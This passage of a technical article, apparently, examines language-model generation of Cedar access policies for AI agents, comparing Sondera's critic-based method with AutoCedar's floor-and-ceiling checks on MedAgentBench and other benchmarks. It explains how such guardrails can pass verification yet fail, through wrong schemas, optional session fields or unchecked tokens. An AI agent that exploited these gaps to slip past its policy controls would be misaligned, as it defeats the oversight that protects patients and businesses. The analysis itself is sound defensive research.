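OpenShell is young. The CNCF, the foundation that also hosts Cedar, accepted it on 10 November into its Sandbox, a category for experimental software that few organisations have tested in production (CNCF, 2026).

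### Two ways to have a language model write the policy

Most companies have their access rules in handbooks and contracts, not in Cedar. Two 2026 studies had language models do the translation.

Mondl and colleagues, at the company Sondera, generate Cedar policies from an agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and a written policy. A program builds the Cedar schema from the tool descriptions, and a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, writes candidate policies. Two critics check them. The hard critic uses Cedar's own tools to look for syntax errors, schema violations, conflicting rules and rules with no effect. The soft critic, another language model, judges whether the policies match the original text. The generator revises the policies in response to both.

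Mondl and colleagues tested this on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that use medical records. Hong and colleagues had earlier written an 88-rule safety policy for it and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl's team replayed recorded agent runs through their generated policies and counted how many runs Cedar blocked. They also had a model copy some constraints from the earlier study's code, because the written policy didn't contain them.

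In the adversarial runs that had already passed the hand-coded rules, Cedar blocked 42 of 49. The other seven contained no attempt to change a record. This sounds impressive until one looks at the ordinary tasks:

| Runs with at least one attempted change | Blocked by Cedar |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 253 of 259 |
| Adversarial tasks | 99 of 99 |

A single rule that forbade every change would have blocked all 358. Some of the ordinary runs broke the written policy, so blocking them may have been correct. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before any change. MedAgentBench has no safety policy that would prompt an agent to do this. But Mondl and colleagues measured only coverage, so the experiment can't show whether an agent that followed the rules could still finish its work. They warn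 that developers may switch off policies that are too strict.

The coverage is also hard to determine. The paper reports that the generated policies cover more than the 23 hand-coded rules, but gives no total. Comments in the generated files divide the written policy into 56 points instead of 88 rules, and list Cedar rules for fewer than 20 of them. Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules because they concern things such as how the agent presents itself, which Cedar can't check.

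#### AutoCedar's floors and ceilings

Vatsa and colleagues begin by fixing what the policy has to achieve. Their system, AutoCedar, calculates two kinds of boundary from the written requirements. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is a set that it may not go beyond:

```
floor ⊆ requests the policy allows ⊆ ceiling
```

Suppose the company's handbook lets payment agents pay up to 250 euros on a pending booking, prohibits payment to anyone except the supplier, and denies everything else. A language model would write each requirement as a small piece of Cedar, and a reviewer, either a person or another model, would approve each piece. AutoCedar would then combine them. The floor is the set of payments within the limit, on pending bookings, to the right supplier. The ceiling is the same set because the handbook's list of permitted payments is complete. If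 the handbook didn't make clear whether the list was complete, AutoCedar would prompt the reviewer for an answer. If the list weren't complete, the ceiling would exclude only prohibited payments, and the final policy could allow or deny any payment between the floor and the ceiling.

The model then writes the actual policy. After each attempt, the symbolic compiler checks every floor and ceiling. If the policy goes beyond a ceiling, the model is told to tighten it and shown a request that demonstrates the fault. If the policy refuses something in a floor, the model is told to loosen it. The model can't change the boundaries, and by default it has 20 attempts.

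On 221 benchmark tasks with ready-made boundaries, AutoCedar found a passing policy every time with both models, averaging 1.67 attempts with GPT-5.5 and 2.51 with Claude Haiku 4.5. On a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 85 when it saw only the requirements and the schema. It passed 94 when it could retry using raw error messages from Cedar's tools, and all 100 with AutoCedar's more specific feedback. These results show that a model can write a policy that meets a formal target when someone else has already written the target.

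The fairer test of whether a policy says what was meant used 200 cases for which a separate program had produced a correct reference policy. It compared AutoCedar with a baseline in which the same model, given the same schema, wrote the policy directly. A policy counted as correct only if the solver found that it allowed exactly the same requests as the reference.

| | Direct generation | AutoCedar |
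|---|---|---|
| Finished | 200 | 197 |
| Matched the reference | 132 | 178 |

A language model had also written the plain-English requirements for these cases from structured specifications, so they were probably clearer than a real handbook.

The third test used requirements documents for course registration, conference reviewing and medical records, and each method now had to write its own schema. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of 316 requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation's schemas could express 253, and its policies decided 109 of those correctly. Nearly all of direct generation's mistakes came from the medical system, where its schema used categories too broad to distinguish the cases that mattered. On the other two documents, direct generation decided 58 of 64 expressible requests correctly, so the size of AutoCedar's advantage depends heavily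 on the document.

Setting the boundaries is the harder part of the work. When AutoCedar calculates them itself, it doesn't strictly need the model to write a policy, because the floors are already valid Cedar policies and, as Vatsa and colleagues point out, joining them would satisfy every check. The model's version may be easier to read, since it can put a prohibition in one `forbid` instead of repeating it in every `permit`.

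### Passing every check and still being wrong

A solver can prove that a policy fits its boundaries, but it can't check whether those boundaries match what the company intended. AutoCedar's errors in the reference test show this most clearly. In all 19 cases where the finished policy passed its checks but didn't match the reference, the boundaries were wrong. In 17 of them, a floor included requests that the reference denied, so AutoCedar required the policy to allow requests it should have refused.

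A mistake in the schema can be even harder to notice. In one of the paper's examples, members of a band may download the band's new album. If the schema records "band member" as a role, the natural rule lets a member of any band download it. The rule is valid, sometimes applies and conflicts with nothing. AutoCedar's later checks use the same schema, so they can't detect the mistake either. For booking 17, a "supplier" role would cause the same problem, because a payment to any supplier would count as a payment to the right one.

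The medical policies contain a different example. Several of their rules follow this pattern, adapted here to the booking:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"ProcessPayment",
  resource is Booking
)
when {
  context has session &&
  context.session.payment_confirmed == false
};
```

The schema makes the session data optional. If the surrounding program doesn't send it, this rule has the same gap as the reversed version of `supplier-only`. The forbid doesn't apply, and there is no error for the validator or the harness to catch. A general rule that permits everything by default then allows the request unless another forbid blocks it. Checks for conflicts and rules with no effect don't test for this gap, but a solver would find it immediately if somebody used one to check whether the set permits any unconfirmed payment, including one with no session data.

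Mondl and colleagues rely on the soft critic to catch policies that are formally correct but don't match the intended meaning, and on Cedar being readable enough for a security engineer to audit. The critic can compare a rule with the sentence it came from, which no solver can do. But the critic is a language model judging another model's interpretation of that sentence, and the study doesn't report how often it was right.

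Amazon's AgentCore can also generate Cedar policies from a plain-language description. According to Vatsa and colleagues, AgentCore and Mondl's system both check the generated policies for general faults, such as conflicts and rules with no effect, but do not check them against separately approved requirements. A generated rule that let agents pay for cancelled bookings could pass these checks.

Vatsa and colleagues instead have a reviewer approve the conditions before the policy is written. A reviewer can judge a short condition next to its source sentence more easily than a finished policy with 80 interacting rules. AutoCedar also records which sentence each condition came from. If the reviewer later decides that a limit applies to each booking rather than each payment, only the affected conditions need approval again, and the system checks the new policy against the updated boundaries.

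This helps only if the reviewers are good, and the study didn't evaluate the version in which people approve the conditions. In a separate comparison, 14 participants preferred AutoCedar's policies to directly generated ones in 82 of 98 answers, but people can prefer a policy that is wrong. For payments, the most practical step is probably to have someone who knows the business write a few boundaries by hand, such as "never pay for a booking that isn't pending", and check every new version of the policy against them.

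### Outside the formula

The solver allows facts in the context to take any value. The schema in the medical study includes 15 yes-or-no facts about the session, such as whether the user has confirmed a change and whether the current call repeats an earlier one. Ordinary code computes these before Cedar runs. If that code counts "yes, but check the dose first" as confirmation, the agent can change the record without the user's approval, even though every proof about the policy remains valid.

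Policy analysis also doesn't cover the token checks. A proof that `pay-pending` never permits more than 250 euros doesn't show whether the enforcement component checked the token's signature, revocation status or proof of possession. A component that skipped all three checks could send Cedar the same request. PEDIGREE is a partial exception, since a solver can compare the Cedar policies in its tokens, but other code still has to verify the signatures.

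The analysis also doesn't cover what happens after Cedar returns Allow, such as whether the component pays the amount it checked and records the right next state. Each formula describes a single request, so the solver can't detect the problem with simultaneous payments. A company has to test the component for that, for example by sending it two requests to pay for booking 17 at once and checking that the hotel receives only one payment.
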